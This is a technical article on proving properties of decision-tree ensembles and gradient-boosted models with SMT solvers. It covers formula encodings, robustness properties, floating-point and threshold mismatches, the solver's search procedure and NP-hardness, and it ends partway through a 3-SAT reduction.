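# SMT-based verification of decision-tree ensembles and gradient-boosted models

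## Tree ensembles, satisfiability solvers and what is being proved

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted models are the two main kinds. SMT-based verification checks whether a trained ensemble has a desired property. A program translates the model and the property into a single logical formula. A general-purpose solver then either proves that the property holds for every input in a stated range or returns an input that violates it. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, the kind of problem these solvers decide.

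### Trees, boxes and ensembles

A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature (a column of the input data, such as an applicant's income) with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which test comes next. The tests end at a leaf, which holds a constant output. For example, a small tree for loan applications outputs −2 if income is at most 30 (in thousands). If income is above 30, the tree tests debt and outputs +3 if debt is at most 10, or −1 if it is more than 10.

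All applicants who reach the same leaf get the same result on every test along the way, so each leaf corresponds to a region with one interval per feature, usually called a box. The loan tree's three boxes do not overlap, together they cover every possible applicant, and the output is constant within each box. A perfectly balanced tree with *d* layers of tests has 2^*d* boxes. A tree could test a combination of features at one node, which would cut the space along slanted lines, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) note in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that state-of-the-art implementations normally test one feature at a time.

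A single tree tends to overfit, following its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. A random forest counters this by training many trees, each on a random part of the data and features, and averaging their outputs or taking a majority vote. A gradient-boosted model trains its trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Boosted trees are typically shallow, with 2 to 10 layers of tests, and the model's complexity comes from the number of trees.

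Suppose a second tree joins the loan model and contributes −1 if income is at most 20 and +1 otherwise. Three leaves times two leaves makes six combinations, but two are impossible because no income is both above 30 and at most 20. The other four are again boxes. The summed score is −3 for incomes up to 20 and −1 for incomes between 20 and 30. Above 30, it is +4 for applicants with little debt and 0 for the rest. An ensemble of any size likewise divides the input space into finitely many boxes with a constant score in each, though the number of boxes may be extremely large.

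After training, forests and boosted models are nearly the same for a verifier, because both can be treated as sums of tree outputs. An average is a sum divided by the number of trees. A majority vote between two classes is also a sum if each tree contributes +1 or −1 and the sign of the total gives the class (an odd number of trees rules out ties). Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define a tree ensemble as a sum of tree outputs followed by a post-processing function, which divides by the number of trees for a forest and does nothing for a boosted model. To choose between two classes, the model then compares the score with a cut-off, commonly zero. With more than two classes, a boosted classifier computes one score per class and picks the largest. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) formalises it this way. Many libraries then turn the scores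 into probabilities, but the usual transformation keeps their order, so a verifier that checks only the class can leave it out.

### Where these models are in use, and what testing misses

Tree ensembles do best on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) reports that boosted trees are at or near the state of the art on many such tasks, although TabPFN, a transformer built for tables, does better on small datasets. Tree ensembles are the most common kind of model in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms including banks, insurers and non-bank lenders, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported AI use cases, compared with 10% for transformer-based models.

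A medical example has more at stake in each prediction. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a gradient-boosted ensemble with 66 features, warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found that performance varied widely between institutions.

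A model is usually judged by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled cases held back from training. Because these cases come from the same source as the training data, the test set gives a fair estimate of how often the model errs on similar cases, but it gives no information about a box that contains no test cases. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained a boosted model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways towards a river bank or similar open face. The model was 82.5% accurate but broke all four of the physical rules that Kumar checked. Under one of these rules, the model should not predict spreading at a site that is more than 2.5 km from any open face and has shaking below 0.35 g. Only four training sites met both conditions, so mistakes in that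 region could hardly affect the accuracy.

### Satisfiability and proof by negation

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula "*a* and not *b*" is satisfiable because it is true when *a* is true and *b* is false, while "*a* and not *a*" is unsatisfiable. SMT extends the problem to formulas whose parts belong to a richer theory. For tree ensembles, the theory is linear real arithmetic, in which variables stand for real numbers and formulas can add them, multiply them by constants and compare the results.

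Kumar gives a small example with two conditions, *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 10 and *x*₁ < 0. An SMT solver returns "sat" with values that satisfy both, such as *x*₁ = −1 and *x*₂ = 12. If a third condition, *x*₂ < 5, is added, the solver returns "unsat", because a negative number plus a number below 5 cannot exceed 10. The solver derives this contradiction from the inequalities; testing values could not prove it, since there are infinitely many pairs. Tree ensembles are well suited to such formulas because every test compares a feature with a constant and every score is a sum of constants, though there is more than one way to write the formula.

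A property worth proving usually begins with "for all inputs", whereas a solver looks for a single assignment that works. Negation connects the two. A property holds for every input exactly when no input breaks it, so the verifier requests an input that does. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, write the query as

$$F_M \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \rho$$

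where $F_M$ describes the model, $\varphi$ is the property and $\rho$ confines the input to the range of interest. If the answer is unsat, no input in the range violates the property, and the property is proved. If the answer is sat, the values that the solver returns are a counterexample: a concrete input on which the model misbehaves.

One rule for the loan model might be that no applicant with an income of 30 or less gets a positive score. The query combines the model with "income ≤ 30" and "score > 0". The boxes in that region score −3 and −1, so the answer is unsat and the rule holds. A second rule might require a negative score for everyone with debt above 10. The solver could return, as a counterexample, an applicant with income 40 and debt 12, whose score is 0. Anybody can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it. An unsat answer is harder to check by hand, and confidence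 in it depends on the solver and on the translation.

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method, but completeness as a property that many tools give up for speed. Those tools can raise false alarms, which are warnings about models that satisfy the property.

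*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how false alarms arise. Three trees vote on an input whose first feature equals 11, and an attacker may shift that feature by up to 2 in either direction. The first tree changes its vote if the value drops to 10 or below, the second changes its vote if the value rises above 12, and the third keeps its vote throughout. A method that examined the trees one at a time would count two of the three votes as at risk and raise an alarm. But no value is both at most 10 and above 12, so the attacker can flip only one vote and the majority stands. An SMT solver avoids this false alarm because it checks all the trees together on the same input. For linear real arithmetic it is both sound and complete given enough time, but the time needed can be a serious limitation, since a query that times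 out leaves the question undecided.

### Local and global properties

A local property concerns inputs near one given input, for example a particular applicant whose income and debt may each change by up to 1. A global property covers all permitted inputs, as the loan rules do. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's "plausibility of range" is another global property, which requires the output to stay between two fixed bounds for every input. Local properties tend to be easier to verify, since the verifier can discard the many leaves that are too far from the given input to matter. They also establish less, because proofs around a thousand test cases cover only a thousand small boxes and not the space between them. Urban and Miné consider global robustness properties better suited to safety-critical systems.

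### Stability, robustness and correctness

The best-studied local property is stability. A classifier is stable at an input *x* if it assigns the same class to every input within a permitted distance of *x*. Usually each feature may change by at most ε, so the permitted region around *x* is a box. A model that predicts a number is stable at *x* if its output changes by at most δ within that region.

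A stable model can still be wrong. A model that approves every applicant is perfectly stable but useless, as Calzavara and colleagues point out. They therefore call a classifier "robust" at *x* only if it is stable there and labels *x* correctly. Einziger and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "robustness" for stability alone. If a model is stable at 90 of 100 test inputs but misclassifies 5 of those 90, its robustness is 85% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

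Research on neural networks, where "stability" already had a similar technical sense, has added further meanings. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) describes Lipschitz robustness, which requires the change in output to be at most a constant *L* times the change in input. This definition is of little use for tree ensembles because their scores jump at thresholds. Two inputs on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close together while their scores differ by a fixed amount, so no *L* is large enough.

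Strict stability over the whole input range runs into the same difficulty. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness against noise as an unchanged output for every input and every perturbation smaller than ε. If the features are real-valued and the input range is unbroken, any model whose output changes must fail this test, because some pair of inputs less than ε apart lies on either side of the change. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) notes that work on verifying tree ensembles has mainly concerned local robustness. Global versions need some extra condition, such as a large gap between the two scores.

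A solver cannot prove that a model's predictions are all correct, because the true label is known only for labelled cases and no formula gives the rest. It can check whether the model satisfies a rule that someone has written down, but a model that satisfies the rule may still be far from correct. Kumar describes the four physical rules as necessary conditions, with thresholds fitted to Christchurch. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that noise robustness and plausible outputs together are generally not enough to make a system safe.

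A proof also holds only for the input range stated in the query. If the query limits income to 200, the proof doesn't cover an applicant with an income of 250. But with a wider range, the solver may return inputs that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, unless the query excludes them.

The proof also applies only to the model as encoded. Urban and Miné note that verifiers often calculate with exact real numbers, while deployed software uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In a tree ensemble, rounding during the final addition could change the class if a total that is barely negative in exact arithmetic becomes zero or above. The formula normally excludes the code that turns raw records into features.

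### Early work

Verification of these models started later than that of neural networks, partly because, according to Urban and Miné, single decision trees were too easy to verify to be interesting. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, at Berkeley, took the first major step for ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). They computed the nearest input to a given one that a model classifies differently, using mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers, rather than an SMT solver. Tree ensembles were the most easily fooled of the models they compared on handwritten digits. Industrial groups took up the subject a few years later. Törnblom, at the aircraft maker Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani, at Linköping University, presented a method for random forests in November 2018. In 2019 they extended it to gradient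 boosting with a tool called VoTE, which explores the feasible combinations of leaves directly. In April 2019 Sato and colleagues, at Hitachi, published an SMT method for checking output rules, and knew of no earlier use of SMT solvers on tree ensembles. Two months later Einziger and colleagues, at Nokia Bell Labs, released VeriGB, which applies an SMT solver to the stability of gradient-boosted models.

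## How a tree ensemble becomes a formula

An SMT solver takes a formula made of variables, constants and logical connectives, but a training library saves an ensemble as a file of nested nodes. Researchers have used at least four ways to translate the file into a formula. The resulting formulas describe the same model but differ in length and in the kind of solver they need. A translation error can invalidate a proof about the model, because the solver checks only the formula and never runs the model.

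### A two-tree example

A model with two trees and two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is enough to compare the translations. Tree 1 outputs +2 if *x*₁ is below 3 and *x*₂ is below 5, −1 if *x*₁ is below 3 and *x*₂ is at least 5, and −2 if *x*₁ is at least 3. Tree 2 outputs −1 if *x*₁ is below 4 and +3 otherwise. The model adds the two outputs and accepts the input if the total is positive. Of the six combinations of leaves, two would need an *x*₁ that is both below 3 and at least 4. The other four are the model's boxes:

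| Box | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ < 3 and *x*₂ < 5 | +2 | −1 | +1 | accept |
| *x*₁ < 3 and *x*₂ ≥ 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | reject |
| 3 ≤ *x*₁ < 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | reject |
| *x*₁ ≥ 4 | −2 | +3 | +1 | accept |

Only the two impossible combinations, which would total +5 and +2, exceed 1. The property "the total never exceeds 1" is therefore true, but a solver can prove it only if the formula uses the same *x*₁ for both trees.

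### Paths, rules and nested conditions

Einziger and colleagues describe each tree as a list of alternatives, one per leaf. An alternative contains every test on the path from the root to the leaf, together with the leaf's value. With *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the trees' outputs, *s* for the total, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the example becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&[(x_1<3 \wedge x_2<5 \wedge w_1=2) \vee (x_1<3 \wedge x_2\ge 5 \wedge w_1=-1) \vee (x_1\ge 3 \wedge w_1=-2)]\\
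&\wedge\ [(x_1<4 \wedge w_2=-1) \vee (x_1\ge 4 \wedge w_2=3)]\\
&\wedge\ s=w_1+w_2
\end{aligned}$$

To check the property, the verifier adds the condition *s* > 1, and the solver answers unsat.

A full list of paths repeats the tests near the root once for every leaf below them. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, follow the branching of the tree instead, so that tree 1 becomes

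$$(x_1<3 \wedge [(x_2<5 \wedge w_1=2) \vee (x_2\ge 5 \wedge w_1=-1)]) \vee (x_1\ge 3 \wedge w_1=-2)$$

The saving grows with depth. A balanced tree with five layers of tests has 32 leaves, so the list of paths contains 160 tests. The nested version contains 62, because each of the tree's 31 tests appears once as it stands and once negated.

Sato and colleagues turn every path into a rule and require all the rules to hold. Tree 1 then reads

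$$(x_1<3 \wedge x_2<5 \rightarrow w_1=2) \wedge (x_1<3 \wedge x_2\ge 5 \rightarrow w_1=-1) \wedge (x_1\ge 3 \rightarrow w_1=-2)$$

and tree 2 gets two rules of the same kind. Every input meets the conditions of exactly one rule per tree, so the rules fix *w*₁ and *w*₂ just as the alternatives do.

The two versions differ in what happens when the translator loses a leaf. If an alternative is missing, no input in that leaf's box satisfies the formula, and the solver can "prove" a property that those inputs break. Without the alternative for *x*₁ ≥ 4, for example, it would prove that the model rejects every input with *x*₁ ≥ 3. If a rule is missing, the tree's output can take any value in that box, which causes false alarms but no false proofs. (VeriGB deletes alternatives on purpose, but only for leaves that the query already excludes.)

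Rules also suit the solver's internal format. SAT and SMT solvers usually work on a list of clauses that must all hold, each joining simple conditions with "or". A rule is already a clause, since "if A and B then C" means "not A, or not B, or C". A list of 32 paths joined by "or", with six conditions each, would expand to 6³² clauses, about 8 × 10²⁴, so solvers add extra variables to keep the converted formula short.

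Kumar writes each tree as a nested if-then-else term, a number whose value depends on conditions. The whole query for the example fits on one line:

$$\text{If}(x_1<3,\ \text{If}(x_2<5,\ 2,\ -1),\ -2) + \text{If}(x_1<4,\ -1,\ 3) > 1$$

This is almost a copy of the trees. Each test appears once, so the balanced five-layer tree needs 31, and the features are the formula's only variables. Kumar's 100 trees, with up to five layers each, became a single expression with 2,380 leaf values. The same notation can express an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up lookup tables for single features and pairs of features. The tables for Kumar's four single features took about 2,900 nodes, and those for six pairs took about 23,400.

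### One true-or-false variable per threshold

The fourth encoding uses no real numbers. The example's trees test only whether *x*₁ < 3, *x*₁ < 4 and *x*₂ < 5, so the encoding represents these tests with three Boolean variables, *a*, *b* and *c*. A purely Boolean solver cannot infer from the arithmetic that *a* implies *b*, as an SMT solver can, so the formula must include the ordering constraint *a* → *b*. Otherwise, the solver could make *a* and *c* true and *b* false, reach the impossible total of +5 and report a violation. The constraint leaves six of the eight assignments, one for each combination of the three ranges of *x*₁ and the two ranges of *x*₂.

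Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, use these variables in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which compare a weighted sum of true-or-false variables (counted as 1 or 0) with a constant. They add one variable per node, which is true if the input passes through that node. The root's variable is always true, and at each visited node the threshold variable determines which child comes next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ stand for tree 1's leaves and *q*₁ and *q*₂ for tree 2's, the query becomes

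$$2p_1-p_2-2p_3-q_1+3q_2\ \ge\ 2, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1, \qquad q_1+q_2=1$$

together with the branching rules. The bound is 2 because a whole number above 1 is at least 2. Ahmad and colleagues present the two equations, which allow one leaf per tree, as an optional aid to the solver, but their accuracy guarantee depends on them. The branching rules only switch nodes on. Without the equations, an input with *x*₁ between 3 and 4 could have *p*₁ and *q*₂ switched on as well, and its total would rise from −3 to +2.

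Trained leaf values are rarely whole numbers, so Ahmad and colleagues multiply them by a precision factor α and round each result to a whole number, in the direction that makes a violation easier to find. An unsat answer still proves that no violation exists, but a counterexample may miss the required score by up to (*m* + 1)/α, where *m* is the number of trees. They set α to 10*m*, which limits the shortfall to about 0.1.

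Naik and colleagues use the same threshold variables to build algebraic decision diagrams, graphs that test the variables in a fixed order and end in a number. Adding the trees' diagrams together gives one diagram for the whole ensemble, which shows every possible score without a solver. In the example, removing the impossible assignments leaves a diagram that tests *a* first, then *c* if *a* is true or *b* if *a* is false. It has only three end values because both accepting boxes score +1. Compiling a large ensemble into one diagram is cumbersome, so they split the problem into parts.

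| Encoding | Size for a balanced five-layer tree | What the solver must handle |
|---|---|---|
| List of paths | 160 tests | linear real arithmetic |
| Nested alternatives | 62 tests | linear real arithmetic |
| Path rules | 160 tests | linear real arithmetic |
| If-then-else terms | 31 tests | linear real arithmetic with conditional terms |
| Threshold variables | up to 31 variables, 62 branching rules | weighted sums of true-or-false variables |

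Trees that test the same thresholds can share variables in the last encoding, so its size per tree may fall as the ensemble grows. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) mix encodings in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They define a true-or-false variable for each threshold and write the path rules using these variables, but keep the features and outputs real-valued.

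A short formula isn't necessarily fast to solve. Ahmad and colleagues searched an 80-tree model for pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and get opposite, fairly confident predictions. The search took 8.3 seconds on average with their encoding and 106 seconds with an SMT encoding of the trees. Both searches used the solver Z3, so the difference came from the formula and the methods Z3 could apply to it.

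### From tree outputs to a decision

Sums and averages of the trees' outputs fit directly into linear arithmetic, but a majority vote needs counting. Let *v*ᵢ be true if tree *i* votes to accept. *ASTERYX* (2022) writes the majority of three trees as a Boolean formula that is true when at least two of the three variables are true. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of trees grows, since there are about 2 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 51 trees out of 101. The usual solution is a counting constraint, *v*₁ + … + *v*₁₀₁ ≥ 51, which standard methods convert into a manageable number of clauses.

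Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, extend this to several classes. Let *v*ᵢₖ be true if tree *i* votes for class *k*, and let *M* be the number of trees. Class *k* gets more votes than class *j* exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_{ik} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \neg v_{ij}\ \ge\ M+1$$

because the second sum counts the trees that do not vote for *j*. If *k* wins ties against *j*, the bound drops to *M*. To require that a class wins overall, the formula needs one inequality per rival, as *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) sets out.

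Since every tree's vote has the same weight, an ordinary SAT solver can handle the whole forest. Izza and Marques-Silva encoded forests of 100 trees this way. A two-class forest trained on banknote data needed 8,068 variables and 16,776 clauses, and one that classifies 26 letters needed about 68,000 clauses. A boosted model's leaves have unequal weights, so its encoding needs weighted sums or real arithmetic.

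A formula that counts votes can classify an input differently from a forest built with the Python library scikit-learn, which averages the trees' probabilities instead. If three trees give acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the forest accepts, although two of the three trees would vote to reject. Izza and Marques-Silva had to override this behaviour in their experiments to make the models match the formula.

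For a boosted classifier with several classes, the formula requires the predicted class to have a higher score than every other class. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class. For a pit viper, the reptile score is 0.0290 and the other six scores lie between −0.0552 and −0.0537. To check whether changing the input could change the prediction, the verifier searches for an input on which another class scores higher than reptile.

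If every comparison between class scores is strict, an input with two equal top scores belongs to no class, and the formula excludes it even though the deployed model returns an answer. Einziger and colleagues break ties by class index. Their printed formula also compares each score with itself, which is always false, so an implementation must skip that comparison.

### Why the probability step can usually go

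With two classes, the usual conversion from score to probability is the logistic function

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

which contains an exponential and therefore falls outside linear arithmetic. But σ always rises with *s*, and σ(0) is 0.5. A probability above 0.5 is the same thing as a score above 0, and the solver can work with the score alone. The example's totals of +1, −2 and −3 correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.12 and 0.05. The softmax function, the counterpart for several classes, divides *e* raised to each class's score by the same sum, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability.

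Some properties of probabilities can be translated into properties of scores. Ahmad and colleagues look for predictions of at least 0.65, which they translate into scores of at least ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62. A limit on how much a probability may change is harder to translate, because no single gap between scores matches a fixed gap between probabilities. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. With three or more classes, even a minimum probability for one class depends on the exponentials of all the scores.

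### Where the formula and the deployed model part ways

The simplest mismatch is a missing constant. Kumar points out that XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, adds a base score to the trees' total but stores it separately from the trees. If the example had a base score of −1.5, the model would reject every input, but a formula that omitted it would still accept two of the four boxes.

A second mismatch concerns values equal to a threshold. XGBoost tests whether a value is below the threshold, while scikit-learn and the boosting library LightGBM test whether it is at most the threshold. In the example, when *x*₁ = 4, tree 2 outputs +3 and the model accepts if the test is "below", but tree 2 outputs −1 and the model rejects if the test is "at most". For a feature that takes only whole numbers, such as a count of late payments, many real cases may share a single value.

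Rounding can also move a threshold. XGBoost uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and the closest such number to 0.42 is roughly 0.419999987. An input of 0.41999999 is below 0.42 but not below the stored threshold, so a formula that uses exactly 0.42 would take a different branch from the model. Kumar avoids this by converting the thresholds and features to 32-bit precision for the encoding.

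Addition is a separate problem because the computer rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which concerns neural networks, gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic with downward rounding, the result is 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. The paper argues that a proof about the full-precision model is about the wrong model, since users run the rounded one.

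For tree ensembles, the rounding errors are usually tiny. In *TreeWalker*, Karatay and Newman (2026) compared XGBoost's 32-bit totals with correctly rounded ones on 117,096 rows from 292 models. Every total differed, but by at most 0.00004. In LightGBM models, which use 64-bit numbers, reordering the trees changed the totals by less than 0.00000001. Errors of this size matter only for inputs whose totals are very near the cut-off, but a solver may well return such an input, since it searches for any violation.

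A safety margin deals with this. If 100 trees have leaf values between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard bound on accumulated rounding error in 32-bit addition is about 0.0003, whatever the order. To prove that the model rejects every input in a region, the verifier searches for an input with a score above −0.0003 instead of above 0, so an unsat answer also holds for the rounded total. Alternatively, the model can use scaled integers, whose sums are exact in any order as long as they don't overflow. *ZKBoost* (2026) redesigns XGBoost this way and reports accuracy within 1% of the original. The redesign is meant for cryptographic proof of correct training, but it would also make the model match its formula more closely.

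Missing values can create combinations that the formula rules out. Boosting libraries let each node send a missing value in a default direction, which may differ between trees. Suppose tree 1 sends a missing *x*₁ to the "below 3" side and tree 2 sends it to the "at least 4" side. If *x*₂ is below 5, the total is +5, which no numeric value of *x*₁ could produce, so the property "the total never exceeds 1" is false for the deployed model. Adding a variable *m* that is true if *x*₁ is missing fixes this. Tree 1's first test becomes "*m* or *x*₁ < 3", and tree 2's becomes "not *m*, and *x*₁ < 4".

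Many pipelines replace a category such as type of employment with one yes-or-no column per option. Unless the formula requires exactly one "yes", the solver may return an applicant who is employed, retired and a student at once. Devos and colleagues warn that impossible inputs like this can produce extremely large outputs because they combine paths that no real case could follow together. The formula must also restrict whole-number features to whole numbers.

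### Replaying counterexamples, and checking a proof

The best safeguard is to run the real model on every counterexample. Kumar did this and found that the scores agreed exactly. If the model behaves correctly on the input, the counterexample is spurious and the encoding probably contains an error. The solver may return a fraction such as 1/3, which floating-point numbers cannot store exactly, so replaying a point well inside the same box is safer than replaying one next to a threshold.

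The replay has to use the deployed software. Karatay and Newman found that tl2cgen, a tool that compiles trees into C code for faster predictions, treated certain ordinary 64-bit values as missing. The output changed for 2,579 of the 2,673 affected rows, by as much as 0.88. A replay in the training library would not have revealed the error.

An unsat answer supplies no input to replay through the model. It may mean that the property holds, or that the translator dropped a leaf or wrote input limits that contradict each other. If the formula required *x*₁ to be both below 3 and at least 4, every query would be unsat and every property would appear proved. Some solvers can output a proof for another program to check, but this confirms only that the formula has no solution, not that the formula matches the model.

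The translation therefore needs its own tests. One is to remove the negated property and confirm that the remaining formula is satisfiable, which exposes contradictory limits. Another is to fix the features to known inputs and compare the formula's score with the model's. Kumar did this with 20 samples for the explainable boosting machine, and the results agreed to within 10⁻¹². Twenty samples will miss many leaves, but a tree ensemble has a finite number of them, so one input per leaf, at most 2,380 for Kumar's boosted model, is enough to compare every leaf value. Inputs exactly at the thresholds can also reveal a confusion between "below" and "at most".

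## How the solver searches, and why the search can take very long

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver treats each condition in the formula, such as *x*₁ < 3 or *w*₁ = 2, as a true-or-false variable and looks for an assignment that satisfies every clause. The arithmetic solver checks whether any numerical values are consistent with that assignment. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) calls this design DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose procedure from the early 1960s underlies most modern SAT solvers, and T is the theory, here linear real arithmetic.

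### A proof and a counterexample, step by step

Written as path rules, the two-tree model consists of five clauses and a sum:

$$\begin{aligned}
&x_1<3 \wedge x_2<5 \rightarrow w_1=2, \qquad x_1<3 \wedge x_2\ge 5 \rightarrow w_1=-1, \qquad x_1\ge 3 \rightarrow w_1=-2,\\
&x_1<4 \rightarrow w_2=-1, \qquad x_1\ge 4 \rightarrow w_2=3, \qquad s=w_1+w_2
\end{aligned}$$

To prove that the total never exceeds 1, the verifier adds the condition *s* > 1. No other condition follows from this yet, so the solver guesses one, say *x*₁ < 3. The arithmetic solver infers *x*₁ < 4, a step called theory propagation. The fourth rule then gives *w*₂ = −1 by unit propagation, which means that when all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the last must be true. Tree 1's output is still undetermined, so the solver guesses *x*₂ < 5, and the first rule gives *w*₁ = 2. The total is 1, which contradicts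 *s* > 1.

The solver learns the clause "not both *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1" from this conflict. It undoes the second guess but keeps the first, *x*₁ < 3, so *w*₂ is still −1. The learned clause then excludes *w*₁ = 2, so *x*₂ must be at least 5 and *w*₁ must be −1. That makes the total −2, which is another conflict. This conflict depends only on the guess *x*₁ < 3, so the solver learns that *x*₁ ≥ 3.

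Tree 1 therefore outputs −2. The solver guesses *x*₁ < 4, gets a total of −3 and learns that *x*₁ ≥ 4. Tree 2 then outputs 3 and the total is 1, which is still too low. There is no guess left to undo, so the answer is unsat.

The run had four conflicts, one for each of the model's boxes. The solver never tried the two impossible combinations, because theory propagation set *x*₁ < 4 to true as soon as the solver guessed *x*₁ < 3.

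With *s* > 0 as the query, the solver looks for any input that the model accepts. The same two opening guesses give a total of 1, every clause holds, and the solver returns sat without a conflict. It might return *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0 as the input. If it had started with *x*₁ ≥ 3 and *x*₁ < 4, it would have run into one conflict first.

On larger formulas, the solver can undo many guesses at once, going back past those that did not contribute to the conflict. It also deletes learned clauses that are no longer useful. If progress is slow, it restarts the search but keeps the remaining learned clauses, which lead it to guess differently.

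### The arithmetic check

The arithmetic solver normally uses a version of the simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities. Dutertre and de Moura designed the most widely used version in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* reports that it is at the core of nearly every state-of-the-art SMT solver, including Z3. This version gives each sum in the formula its own variable, as the example already does with *s*. The equations then stay fixed throughout the search and only the variables' lower and upper bounds change, so the solver only has to restore the old bounds to undo a guess.

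When a variable violates one of its bounds, the procedure looks for another variable in the same equation that can compensate without leaving its own bounds, and shifts it. If there is none, the bounds contradict each other. In the first conflict above, *s* must exceed 1, but *w*₁ is at most 2 and *w*₂ is at most −1, so their total is at most 1. The procedure treats *s* > 1 as *s* ≥ 1 + δ, where δ is an arbitrarily small positive number, so a total of exactly 1 does not satisfy the bound.

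Solvers normally do these calculations in exact fractions. Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, notes that this works well on inequalities with few variables and small coefficients but is slow on denser ones with larger coefficients. The sum over 100 trees has 100 variables, but it is a single equation with coefficients of 1, so one check should be fairly quick. The search can still take long because it may need many checks.

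### Why the sum is the hard part

Threshold conditions such as *x*₁ < 3 and *x*₁ ≥ 4 exclude each other regardless of the rest of the assignment, so this short conflict rules out a large part of the search. A conflict over the sum of the tree outputs is much longer because it involves every tree. In Dutertre and de Moura's procedure, the explanation of a conflict lists a bound for each variable in the equation, so with 100 trees the learned clause has about 100 conditions. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues observe that clauses learned from the theory are especially effective when they are small.

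If the clause refers to exact leaf values, it excludes only the combination that has just failed. If it refers to upper bounds, it also excludes every combination in which each tree outputs the same or less, but this is still a small share of all combinations. Suppose each tree has eight different leaf values and the failed combination used the sixth lowest in every tree. With 10 trees, the clause excludes (6/8)¹⁰ of all combinations, or about 6%. With 100 trees, it excludes about 3 in 10 trillion.

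The solver also detects conflicts over the sum late. The path rules don't limit *w*₁ until the solver has settled which leaf of tree 1 applies, so until then the simplex procedure treats the tree as able to contribute any amount. The verifier can make these conflicts detectable earlier by adding each tree's range to the formula. If the example's formula includes *w*₁ ≤ 2, the guess *x*₁ < 4 is enough to show that *s* is at most 1, and the solver doesn't need to settle which leaf of tree 1 applies.

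Ranges help less in a large model. For example, a query might require a positive total from 100 trees whose outputs each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If the settled trees average −0.1, the solver has to settle 84 trees before the other 16 can no longer lift the total above zero. Until then, the solver cannot rule out its current guesses from the sum alone.

### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

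A different solver would not remove the difficulty altogether. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble can produce a positive score is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means running the model on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size.

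The proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether a formula is satisfiable when each of its clauses joins three conditions with "or", for example "*a* or not *b* or *c*". Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 counts as true. The clause becomes a small tree:

- If *a* is true, output 1. Otherwise test *b*.
- If *b* is false, output 1. Otherwise test *c*.
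- If *c* is true, output 1. Otherwise output 0.

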